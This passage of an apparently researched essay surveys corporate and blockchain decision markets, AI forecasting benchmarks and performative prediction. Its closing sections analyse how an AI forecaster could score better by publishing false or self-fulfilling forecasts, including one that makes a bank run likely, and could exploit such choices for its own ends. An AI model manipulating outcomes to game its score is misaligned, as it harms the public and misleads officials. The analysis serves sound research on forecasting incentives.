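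Even if the bets were conditional, selection bias alone wouldn't explain the prices, because it makes a conditional price a poor guide to untested features but leaves it accurate for tested ones. Suppose traders doubted that customers wanted a vacuum cleaner, but priced it at 50 cents because they thought a decision to test it would be a sign of demand. If they were right, half of such features would have succeeded when tested. Ford's prices were apparently wrong for the tested features too, unless the data counted untested features as failures. The Ford markets therefore provide little evidence of how common the bias is.

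Ford combined the prices with the focus groups' verdicts, because focus groups are small and expensive. In 2011 it announced that it had dropped the vacuum cleaner and a bike carrier based on the trading. Since it didn't build either, nobody knows whether customers would have bought them.

The companies' ordinary prediction markets did better. Ford's markets on weekly car sales had a mean squared error 25% lower than its official forecasts, although the sample was small enough that this could be luck. At Google, traders bet heavily that the company would again fail to hire a senior executive, a goal it had missed for six quarters. Management changed its plans and filled the post that quarter. A senior executive mentioned the betting when announcing the change to the whole company, though the repeated failures might have prompted it without the market.

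### Optimism's grants contest

In 2025, Optimism, which runs a family of connected blockchains called the Superchain, compared a decision market with a committee. Each chose five projects from the same list of 22, and each chosen project was to receive 100,000 OP, Optimism's own token. The grants were meant to increase the dollar value of users' deposits in Superchain projects. Traders forecast how much each project's deposits would grow over 84 days if it received a grant, and the market selected the five projects with the highest forecasts.

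The traders used play money. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people took part after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. These were the projects that either side put in its top five:

| Project | Market's rank | Forecast growth | Committee's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | 1 | $59 million | 2 |
| SuperForm | 2 | $48 million | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | 3 | $47 million | 6 |
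| Avantis | 4 | $44 million | Below 10 |
| Polynomial | 5 | $41.2 million | Below 10 |
| Extra Finance | 7 | $39.7 million | 1 |
| Reservoir | 8 | $38.8 million | 5 |
| Gyroscope | 10 | $37.4 million | 4 |

Deposits in the market's five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the committee's five. Nearly all the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which had missed the committee's top five by one point. The market picked the two projects that grew most, which a random draw of five from 22 would do about 4% of the time. It also picked the worst performer among the projects either side chose.

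The forecasts were far too high. Those for the five winners added up to $239 million in growth, but a commenter on the results put the actual figure at about $31 million. Rocket Pool, which the market ranked first and the committee second, still had no deposits on the Superchain at the end. People had apparently confused deposits in Rocket Pool itself with deposits of its token in other projects.

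Optimism suggests that play money was partly to blame, because traders lost nothing by exaggerating. Play money may be enough when a prediction market is used only to forecast. Servan-Schreiber says that an experiment he ran more than twenty years ago disproved the claim that such markets need real stakes. But Optimism used the prices to award grants, so some traders had a reason to inflate the forecasts for projects they favoured, and nobody had much to gain by correcting them.

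The committee was also a weak benchmark. In response to the findings, one participant in the committee's vote, speaking only for itself, said it had received little more than "names on a spreadsheet" and had left some of its votes blank. It thought a random draw would probably have been a better comparison. An organiser answered that the committee had been free to collect its usual detailed applications. Measuring deposits in dollars was another problem, because their value rises whenever the deposited tokens rise in price, so a market could do well by picking projects that were already large.

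Optimism then tested whether the grants had caused any growth. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical forecasts, but only the fifth received a grant, so Optimism could compare projects on either side of the cut-off. Its *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* reports that the grants seemed to increase deposits, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for each project's earlier growth. With five funded projects and 17 unfunded ones, a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

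The contest's question made this result likely, because traders forecast only how much each project would grow with a grant. Suppose one project would grow by $40 million with a grant and $39 million without, while another would grow by $10 million with a grant and not at all without. The contest would fund the first, although a grant would add ten times as much growth at the second. A ministry would make the same mistake if it sent training money to the towns with the highest forecast employment. It would need to compare forecasts for each town with and without the money.

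### A grant decided with real money

The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency exchange, ran a similar contest with real deposits in July 2025. The foundation's *Conditional Funding Markets launch for Unichain lending protocols* explains that four lending projects competed for $100,000. Morpho, which had the highest forecast, won.

*Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update* (Walsh, 2025) reports $70,000 of trading and says Morpho's deposits averaged $207 million over 30 days. It also lists a separate $250,000 commitment to Morpho for lending incentives, so the growth is hard to attribute to the grant. The foundation committed another $250,000 to Butter, the company that ran the markets, more than the market gave away. That might be reasonable for a first trial, but it suggests that decision markets are a costly way to make small decisions.

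### MetaDAO

MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, uses markets to make binding decisions on proposals. Traders bet on what the price of its token will be if a proposal passes and what it will be if the proposal fails. According to *The Beauty of Futarchy*, published by Bankless, the proposal passes if the "pass" price averages at least 3% above the "fail" price, and software then carries it out.

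Traders have sometimes overruled the people in charge. In MetaDAO's market, they once approved destroying some of MetaDAO's tokens against its team's wishes. Traders in the market for mtnCapital, an investment fund that had lost momentum, approved closing the fund and returning the money to its holders. A market that can close an organization has some appeal, because public bodies seldom close themselves.

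Other organisations have adopted the system. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* reports that at least a dozen teams had used MetaDAO's markets. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counts six token launches in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in each earlier quarter. MetaDAO's revenue then fell by almost 80%, to $556,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*.

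Proposals approved by a decision market haven't always been carried out. In June 2026 traders approved an offer to buy out holders of a token called ZKFG at up to 15 cents per token, but nobody carried it out. A buyout passed only on the third attempt, as Solana Compass reports in *MetaDAO's futarchy just executed its first onchain take-private*.

People also retain some control over MetaDAO's decisions. Blockworks reports that all decision-making power formally runs through MetaDAO's markets, but *DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024) describes MetaDAO's use of "benevolent dictators" who can act without waiting for the market to approve a proposal.

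None of this shows whether MetaDAO's decisions were better than a board's would have been, because nobody can observe the token's price under the options that lost. The token's price isn't a reliable sign of success either. Blockworks Research found that it had risen 58% in a month despite the fall in revenue.

GnosisDAO, another blockchain organisation, is running a test closer to what a cautious government might try. Its members approved a nine-month pilot, set out by kas.eth in *GIP-145*, in which a small display beside each official proposal shows the market's forecast of its effect on the token's price. Voters can ignore the forecast, so the pilot could show whether people who keep the power to decide consider what a market predicts.

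### Why a token price is an easier target than national welfare

A token's price is available every second, and no statistics office has to calculate it. Traders in a MetaDAO market end up holding either the token or dollars as soon as the decision is made, so they don't have to leave their money on deposit for years to find out whether they were right. The price also reflects expectations about the distant future, so the organisation doesn't have to choose a date for measuring success.

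Decisions at these organisations are large compared with what the market measures. A proposal to spend a third of a small treasury could easily move the token's price by 3%. Very few laws change GDP by that much, so a market with MetaDAO's 3% threshold would reject nearly all good laws.

Token holders also mostly want the same thing, a higher price, and can sell if they dislike a decision, whereas citizens disagree about what welfare means and can't easily leave. A token price leaves out everyone who doesn't hold the token, which may be acceptable for an investment fund but not for a country. A record of success at MetaDAO would therefore be encouraging evidence about the trading mechanism, but almost no evidence about whether a government could define a welfare measure worth trading on.

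### Proposals designed to beat the market

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an August 2026 post on the forum Ethereum Research, argues that even token-price markets are easy to exploit. The post assumes that a proposal passes if the "pass" price is at least 2% above the "fail" price.

In one example, someone proposes that an organisation pay their firm $1 million for unnecessary consulting. The token would be worth $1.00 if the proposal failed and 98 cents if it passed. To get it passed, the proposer has to hold the pass price at $1.02, overpaying by 4 cents on every token bought. If other traders sell 10 million tokens at that price, the manipulation costs $400,000 and earns $1 million. The proposer would only break even if traders sold 25 million.

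Many holders won't sell, even if they think the proposal is harmful. Selling means giving up the token if the proposal passes, and people who expect the token to double won't do that to avoid a 2% loss. Letting outsiders bet against the proposal would help, but they would risk losing money if the firm knew something they didn't.

Proposers can increase that risk by being vague. Suppose a proposer asks for $750,000 and keeps the details confidential. A sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that the deal is bad, in which case selling a million tokens would earn $26,000, and a 40% chance that it is very good, in which case the sale would lose $60,000. Selling would lose the sceptic $8,400 on average, so they don't trade, even though they think the deal is probably bad.

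A contractor can also treat the work as optional. Suppose the organisation offers $300,000 for a partnership that would cost the contractor $180,000 to deliver. If propping up the price costs only $120,000, the contractor does that instead of the work and still takes the payment. If heavy selling would raise that cost to $300,000, the contractor delivers the partnership, and the tokens it has bought turn out to be worth what it paid.

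The most troubling example for a government involves a threat. A company asks for $500,000 to continue providing an essential service worth $100,000, and threatens to do damage if it is refused. The token would be worth 99 cents if the proposal passed. If the proposal failed, the token would be worth $1.00 without the threat but only 96.5 cents with it, so the proposal passes. The prices are correct, and so is the causal comparison between them. The organisation would be better off with a policy of never paying, but it can't keep to that policy if it must decide each proposal on its merits. A factory owner who threatened to close unless the state paid a subsidy could exploit a national decision market in the same way.

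One reader, who had seen somebody ask the organisation Kleros for an overpaid job, objected that traders would react more strongly than this. The job might have cost 1% or 2% of the token's value, but the reader would have sold at a discount of 5% to 10% had it been approved, because approval would show that the organisation was open to exploitation. In this case, decision selection bias would help protect the organisation. The post's author replied that removing the bias for other reasons would also remove this protection, and that many holders would still prefer to keep their tokens.

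The post uses invented figures rather than records of actual thefts, so it doesn't show how often such schemes would succeed. As a defence, it proposes that reviewers reject vague proposals, threats and contracts that leave delivery optional. But the reviewers could then block good proposals and let their own bad ones through, which is a serious problem for an organisation that wants to run without trusted officials. A government already has committees, auditors and courts to screen proposals, and they could also screen those put to a market, but the officials who run them would keep much of the power that futarchy is supposed to take away.

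### What public betting platforms offer policymakers

Kalshi and Polymarket have far more money than any of these trials. For a 2026 analysis, the magazine Asterisk searched about 194,000 markets on the two platforms for ones that could be useful to somebody other than the bettors, and kept 6,797. The author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, and so has an interest in concluding that the markets fall short, but has also long supported prediction markets and built one at Google.

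Trading on 1,710 questions about policy totaled about $1.42 billion. Nearly half of that was on three subjects: a US government shutdown, the nomination of Judy Shelton to chair the Federal Reserve, and a ban on TikTok. The median policy market had only about $30,000 in trading. Asterisk considers the 196 markets on tariffs the most valuable, because businesses could plan around them.

These markets forecast what a government will do. That is what an importer wants to know about a tariff, but the minister deciding on it needs to know how it would affect prices and jobs. Metaculus, a forecasting site that doesn't use betting, has offered conditional questions of that kind. Asterisk reports that neither forecasters nor potential users have taken up these questions.

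More trading was associated with greater accuracy in markets lasting at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, but there was no significant relationship in shorter markets. This is mildly encouraging for policy forecasts, which usually look far ahead. However, the useful markets have not become more accurate since early 2025, and their median trading volume has fallen.

Officials see some of these prices, mostly because newspapers quote them. In June 2025, many experts on the Middle East doubted that the United States would strike Iran's nuclear programme. Prediction markets put the chance of strikes that week at 58% when the bombers were already on their way. But Asterisk found no news story that began with a market, because a subject has to be in the news before it attracts enough traders.

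The platforms have done worse on subjects that interest public agencies more than gamblers. In 2021 Kalshi opened weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which averaged $8,000 each. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed a threshold they passed a week later, when the Omicron variant arrived. No hospital system or health agency seems to have adopted the forecasts. Metaculus has published well-calibrated forecasts on global risks for over ten years with little effect on institutions, so accuracy alone may not persuade officials to use them.

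### Where a government could start

Some intelligence agencies, including the CIA, and analysts in the British government have tried internal prediction markets, but Asterisk describes all such trials as small. In *Federal Futarchy*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson discusses how the US government might go further and try decision markets. He cites several apparently successful field experiments but no government that has acted on one.

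Hanson would like to see markets on the biggest bills and executive orders, where good advice would be worth most. But such decisions are rare and their results take years to appear, so testing the method on them would be slow. Small, frequent decisions would provide evidence much sooner. An agency could use markets to estimate how late each project would be under its present manager and under a new one, or how a supervisor would rate a job applicant a few years after they were hired.

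He also suggests giving each agency its own measure, such as reoffending rates for prisons or passenger numbers for transport. This would help meet one of his conditions, that the options should plausibly lead to outcomes more than about 1% apart. A new prison education scheme might reduce reoffending by several percent but have too small an effect on GDP to detect. The agency would need many more than five decisions, and another way of making the same decisions for comparison, which Optimism's committee was supposed to provide.

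## How well AI systems forecast, and whether that extends to policy effects

Few people bet on policy questions, and fewer still on conditional ones. An AI forecaster needs no traders, so a ministry can ask it about an obscure licensing law as easily as about a presidential election. Researchers have tested extensively how well AI systems forecast events, but have done much less testing of whether they can predict the effects a policy would have.

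### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters combine a general-purpose language model with a program, called a scaffold, that takes the model through a set research procedure. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlined the procedure of one company, Cassi AI. For the stimulus bill, a system of this kind would split the question into smaller ones, such as how fast firms are hiring and what happened after earlier packages. It would search for recent material on each and discard anything old or irrelevant. Several models would then make forecasts, and another would review their reasoning and settle on a final probability.

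Simpler systems just average the drafts, which still helps. Suppose three drafts put the chance of unemployment below 5% at 55%, 70% and 85%. If unemployment does fall below 5%, their Brier penalties average 0.105, while the penalty for the average forecast of 70% is 0.09. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.505 and 0.49. Either way, the average forecast's penalty is 0.015 lower than the drafts' average penalty, though the best draft may do better.

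Averaging in poor forecasters can still make a combined forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a Metaculus contest between AI systems and professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best bots was almost level with the professionals, but a team of all 274 trailed them by 12 points per question.

Developers can also correct a system's calibration. If events it rated at 90% have happened only 80% of the time, developers can lower its future 90% forecasts to 80%. This requires a long record of resolved questions of the same kind, which exists for elections and share prices but hardly exists for the effects of laws.

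In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked a commercial AI system whether the American rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system gave a 7% chance after five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5–10%. All three could be wrong, but a ministry that hired a team of human forecasters would wait weeks and pay thousands of dollars for an answer.

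### Level with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on the platform questions.

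AI systems have done about as well in live competition. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions, open to people and bots. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup by 20 August. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build the bots. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported the first win by an AI. Forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning that summer at 15%. Luck matters a good deal over fifty questions, so one win doesn't establish that the best bot is better than the best person.

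FutureEval, the contest with 274 bots, gives a steadier measure. In summer 2026 the ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, far too little to be statistically significant, though four of the professionals still finished ahead of every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

Most of these questions resolve within months, but a stimulus bill takes years to have its full effect. Forecasters may also do worse on subjects that are changing quickly. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that many forecasts have underestimated AI progress. For example, earlier that summer, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems in 2026 at only 5%.

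### The frozen baseline and the visible price

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, objects that the superforecasters in ForecastBench made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update them. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its statistical adjustment for the time gap becomes less reliable as time passes. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. The objection applies less to FutureEval, where professionals make new forecasts every season and AI systems have still nearly caught up with them.

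A second objection is that ForecastBench's main contest gives entrants the market price for each platform question as it stood ten days before the forecast was due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with those prices. It found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and that none was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest, and each is significantly more accurate than the price if tested alone.

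This matters for a government because most policy questions have no market price to look at. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the price, and Dominus compares the results on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the market price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the market price | 68.1 |
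| Copying the market price | 70.9 |

Without the market price, these models did barely better than always answering 50%. They also lacked the research tools of the best systems, so the table understates how well a good AI forecaster would do without the price. Nobody has compared the best systems with and without it.

Some AI systems can apparently beat market prices. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. But a bettor can choose only the markets where the price looks wrong, while a ForecastBench entrant must answer nearly every question. A ministry is more like the entrant, because it needs forecasts for the bills it is considering.

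### Why conditional forecasts are hard to grade

Several companies already sell conditional forecasts, but nobody has shown that their systems' accuracy on ordinary questions extends to conditional ones. About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand the conditional questions. Experts told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters. A new test was due within a few months.

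Evidence is lacking partly because researchers can never grade the forecast for the option not taken. A more serious problem is that grading the forecast for the option taken can reward the wrong answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that an ordinary proper scoring rule, applied to whichever option was taken, gives the best expected score to the correct conditional estimate, which may differ from the causal estimate.

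Suppose developers train an AI on many decisions like the first stimulus example, and penalise it by the square of its error. Its average penalty is 1.44 if it forecasts unemployment of 7.6% with the bill and 5.4% without, but 4 if it gives the causal figures of 6% and 7%. Training would therefore push it away from the figures the government needs. Showing it the officials' private recession forecasts wouldn't solve this, because no past case would show what happens when officials ignore a warning.

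Researchers can also check whether a system's forecasts are consistent without waiting for the outcome. If the bill has a 50% chance of passing, the overall unemployment forecast must be midway between the forecasts with and without it. A system that forecasts 7.6% with the bill and 5.4% without it should forecast 6.5% overall, so an answer of 7% would be a mistake. But 6% and 7% also average 6.5%, so a system could pass the check with either the misleading pair or the causal one.

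### Replaying a simulated world

In a simulation, unlike in real life, researchers can see what happens both with and without a change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. The researchers saved a game, made a single change, such as adding 500 gold to one treasury, and played on to see what difference it made.

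In a larger study in November, also in *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 language models a report on each saved game and asked for the chances of later events. They then revealed one fact about the game's future and asked again. They calculated the correct probabilities by replaying each game a thousand times. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the revised forecasts were no better than the originals. Every model did worse than a simple rule based only on the event's frequency in other games, though the models hadn't seen those games.

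The study tested policy forecasting with a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. The models predicted new infections after day 20, first with no intervention and then if 25%, 50% or 90% of people received an effective vaccine on day 21. All 23 models in this comparison did better than a method that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. Average errors were about three times as large at 25% coverage as at 90%, perhaps because few infections are left to predict when nearly everyone is protected.

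In the simulation without vaccination, only 7 of the 24 AI models beat standard epidemic equations given the same information. A health ministry should presumably run the equations too, or have the AI run them. Lee and colleagues ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting and gave them no research tools, so the results probably understate what a full AI forecaster could do. The simulated epidemic was far simpler than a real one, where people change their behaviour and refuse vaccines.

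When the models forecast how far a quantity might rise in the game Freeciv, they set the upper end too low, and the same error appeared with real data. In a calibrated forecast, outcomes exceed the 75th percentile a quarter of the time. In Freeciv they exceeded it 56% of the time at the longest horizon, and in historical American measles outbreaks 82% of the time at 20 weeks. A government that relied on such forecasts would prepare too little for bad outcomes.

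### Forecasting trials before their results come out

Randomised trials offer a better test, because they measure causal effects in real populations. The AI must not have seen the results, which rules out most published trials. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) therefore used preregistered studies whose results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models predicted the effects from the registered plans, without internet access.

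The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was eligible for 862 of them, from 21 papers. Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations of the outcome to compare studies of income with studies of school attendance. The table gives the mean squared error, first against the reported results and then, for papers where this was possible, after subtracting the trials' sampling error.

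| Forecast | Against reported results | After subtracting sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |

In the last column, the AI's squared error was about 60% lower than that of assuming no effect. A typical effect was about 0.2 standard deviations, so the AI typically missed by about 0.12. That is accurate enough to help pick out policies with unusually large effects, but not to choose between two similar training schemes.

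The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Each model produced a range for each effect that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models it did so between 75% and 83% of the time. Errors were larger where the ranges were wider, so a ministry could use the width to decide which policies most needed their own trial.

This study is the best evidence so far that AI systems can forecast what an intervention causes, as opposed to what accompanies it. Vivalt took care to exclude results that the models might have seen, and the models still did better than the benchmarks without the papers they had predicted most accurately. But the study doesn't compare them with human experts on the same questions. It also covers only trials with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to predict, and many of these have little to do with government, such as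 trials of how a pricing offer affects purchases in a shop.

Governments also need forecasts for policies that nobody can randomise. Two of the 36 papers studied such policies, bans on phones in schools and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. They estimated the effects by comparing how outcomes changed in places with and without the policy. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) uses a related method to test language models and twelve human forecasters on five policy changes affecting fact-checking on the Chinese social network Weibo. A statistical model projects what activity would have been without each change, and forecasters say whether actual activity was higher, lower or about the same. Natural experiments like these could greatly widen the range of test questions, but the correct answers would themselves be estimates, and an accurate forecaster may be marked wrong if an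 estimate is wrong.

### Simulated people and the effects of policies

Another approach is to have an AI play each participant in a trial and then compare the simulated groups. In a promising early test, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, simulated 70 American survey experiments with GPT-4 and found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The model therefore largely put the effects in the right order, but it could still have got their sizes wrong.

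Later studies found that simulated people can answer realistically and still give wrong estimates of effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. Three small models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regressions did, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were twice as large. Choosing the prompt that produced the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. The models also exaggerated the link between what people believe and what they do.

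Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, found the same problem in trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related trials and surveys predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Training the models on a pilot sample from the trial itself brought their predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones. But their estimates of the effects mostly reproduced chance errors in the pilot, and were statistically no better than assuming no effect.

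These findings seem to conflict with Vivalt's, but the models or the task could explain the difference. Vivalt used the strongest recent models and asked them to predict the effect directly, while the other two studies used older or smaller models and asked them to imitate individuals. Nobody has yet separated the two explanations. For now, a government shouldn't trust a simulated population's response to a tax cut merely because the simulation reproduces current employment and survey answers.

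### Comparison with a conditional market

A conditional market needs an observable event to settle its bets, so it can't pay traders for predicting a causal effect itself. An AI forecaster has no bets to refund, so it can analyse an option that will probably lose as thoroughly as the favourite. A government can also ask it directly what a bill would cause. Alexander suggested this in July, but the experts he consulted for his November article weren't enthusiastic about relying on such a prompt.

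They preferred to combine many conditional forecasts into a causal one, much like the four markets that controlled for a recession in the stimulus example. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, so comparing two options takes 2,048 forecasts. Running that many markets would be impractical, but at $8 each the AI's forecasts would cost only about $16,000. The AI would still have to choose the right circumstances to include, and many of its forecasts would be for combinations that have never occurred. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has measured how well it works.

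Whether an AI gives causal answers also depends on its training. Language models are trained on text that includes economists' trials and arguments about cause and effect, which may explain Vivalt's results. Developers who then train a model only on resolved questions reward it for using the same misleading patterns that traders would price in. They could also train it on trial results, or on simulated worlds where the experimenter chooses the policy. Lee and colleagues suggest using their simulations this way, though nobody knows whether the skill would carry over to real policy.

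A national stimulus bill may never be tested in a trial that could be used to check an AI's forecast, but a government could run trials of smaller policies. A ministry testing five training schemes, for example, could record an AI's forecast for each one before the trials began. Five results would be enough to detect only large errors, but by repeating this every year the ministry would gradually build a track record for causal forecasts like the one ForecastBench provides for ordinary forecasts.

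## AI forecasters that influence what they predict

AI systems have caught up with superforecasters in contests about events that the forecasts hardly affect. If an AI system supplied a government's official forecasts, however, ministers, firms and traders would act on them, and the system's developers might then grade it on outcomes that its forecasts had helped to cause.

Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020. In one of their examples, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate to cover the risk. The higher payments make default more likely, and the bank's records then seem to confirm the model.

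### Retraining on outcomes that the forecast has changed

Developers usually look for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. Write θ for the model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes once that model is in use, and ℓ for its error on a single case *Z*. The expected error is then

E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from D(θ).

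The settings appear twice because they determine both the forecasts and the outcomes against which developers check them. A model is optimal if it has the lowest expected error after everyone has reacted to it. It is stable if no other model would have a lower expected error on the outcomes that this one produces, so developers who retrain it on those outcomes get the same model back. For a single published probability, a stable forecast is a fixed point.

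Suppose firms cut investment when the government's AI forecaster warns of a recession, so that announcing a probability *p* makes the true probability 0.4 + 0.4*p*. The only stable forecast is 2/3, or about 67%. Developers who began with a forecast of 50% and kept retraining the forecaster would gradually approach 67%, as the hospital forecaster approached 47% by trial and error.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles in this way if

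ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how far outcomes shift when the model changes by one unit, γ is the smallest curvature of the error measure, and β is the fastest rate at which its slope can change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than one point. In the recession example, it moves the outcome by 0.4 points. Retraining can fail to settle if any of the theorem's conditions is not met. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes later work that extends the method to neural networks and slows retraining to avoid large jumps.

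A stable forecast can score poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining converges on the model with the highest expected error. This would happen if the true probability of recession were 0.1 + 0.8*p*, where *p* is the announced probability. The stable forecast would be 50%, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.25, while announcing 0% or 100% would cut the penalty to 0.10. Only the 50% forecast would match the true probability, but it would also make a recession as hard to predict as possible.

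### When a false forecast scores better

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast leaves the outcome alone. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, although most later work has left it unstated. In the first recession example, dropping the assumption changes which forecast earns the best score:

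| Announced chance of recession | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.400 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 67% | 67% | 0.222 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.208 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The correct forecast has a penalty of 0.222. Announcing that a recession is certain has a lower penalty, 0.2. That forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04, but it also makes a recession more likely and so easier to predict, which subtracts 0.062. Scores range from worst for the forecast that harms the economy least to best for the one that harms it most.

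Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that if outcomes vary smoothly with the forecast, in a way that has no special relation to the scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct, except perhaps at 0% or 100%.

Limits on a forecast's influence also limit its error. Under the Brier score, if a one-point change in the forecast changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome by at most *α* points, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by at most *α* times its own distance from 50%. The error therefore can't exceed *α* times 50 points. In the recession example, *α* is 0.4 and the error reaches the maximum of 20 points. With an *α* of 0.1, it would be at most 5 points.

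The direction of the error depends on how people react. A forecast that helps fulfil itself scores better if it is too extreme, and one that helps defeat itself scores better if it is slightly too cautious. In the earlier example of emergency hospital wards, where the government acted with a probability equal to the forecast, the correct forecast was 47.1% and the best-scoring one was 47.9%. The forecaster had almost no incentive to lie in that case, but the correct forecast did not help the hospitals.

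A different scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event as close to a correct one as the government likes, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any such rule must penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. To keep the error in the recession example to one percentage point, the rule they use would have to penalize a mistake near 67% nearly 800 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. For forecasts with three or more possible outcomes, such as recession, slow growth and fast growth, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

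A forecaster has an incentive to move the outcome only if it takes account of its own influence. Oesterheld and colleagues find that if each trader has only a small weight in a prediction market, the price ends up close to a fixed point, because no trader gains much by trying to move the outcome. A single AI system that supplies the official forecast has all the influence those traders would have shared.

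### Choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts

An honest forecaster may still have to choose between several forecasts that would each prove correct, such as 5%, 50% and 95% in the earlier example of a bank. The expected Brier penalty for a correct forecast is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.0475 for both 5% and 95%. If pessimistic forecasts caused panic slightly more reliably than optimistic ones caused calm, so that the correct pessimistic forecast was 97%, its penalty would be 0.029, and the forecaster would score best by publishing the forecast that makes a bank run likely.

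An audit of past forecasts wouldn't reveal such a choice. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes but whose forecasts no efficient statistical test can distinguish from the truth. For example, 95% of the banks given a 95% chance of failing would fail, so the forecasts would be well calibrated.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, accepts that forecasts influence people, since that is why people ask for them. He worries that a capable system could learn to use the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts for its own ends. He proposes that the system instead report a range set by a fixed rule. Under fairly mild assumptions, the range runs from the event's probability if the system gives no answer to the fixed point reached by repeatedly revising that forecast to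 account for its own effect. If the bank would have a 30% chance of failing without a forecast, the system would report 5–30%, and if the chance were 60%, it would report 60–95%.

The rule leaves the system no choice, but the second report would hardly calm depositors. A government could instead decide in advance to publish whichever correct forecast does the least harm, which here is 5%. This would be honest, because 5% comes true once people believe it. But if depositors knew that officials always picked the most reassuring forecast, they might stop believing it, and it would no longer come true.

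### What AI systems have been shown to do

None of this shows that an AI system will pursue the reward for a false forecast. When developers train a system on old questions, they compare its answers with outcomes that were already settled. Its answers can't change those outcomes, so this training gives it no practice in influencing what it predicts.

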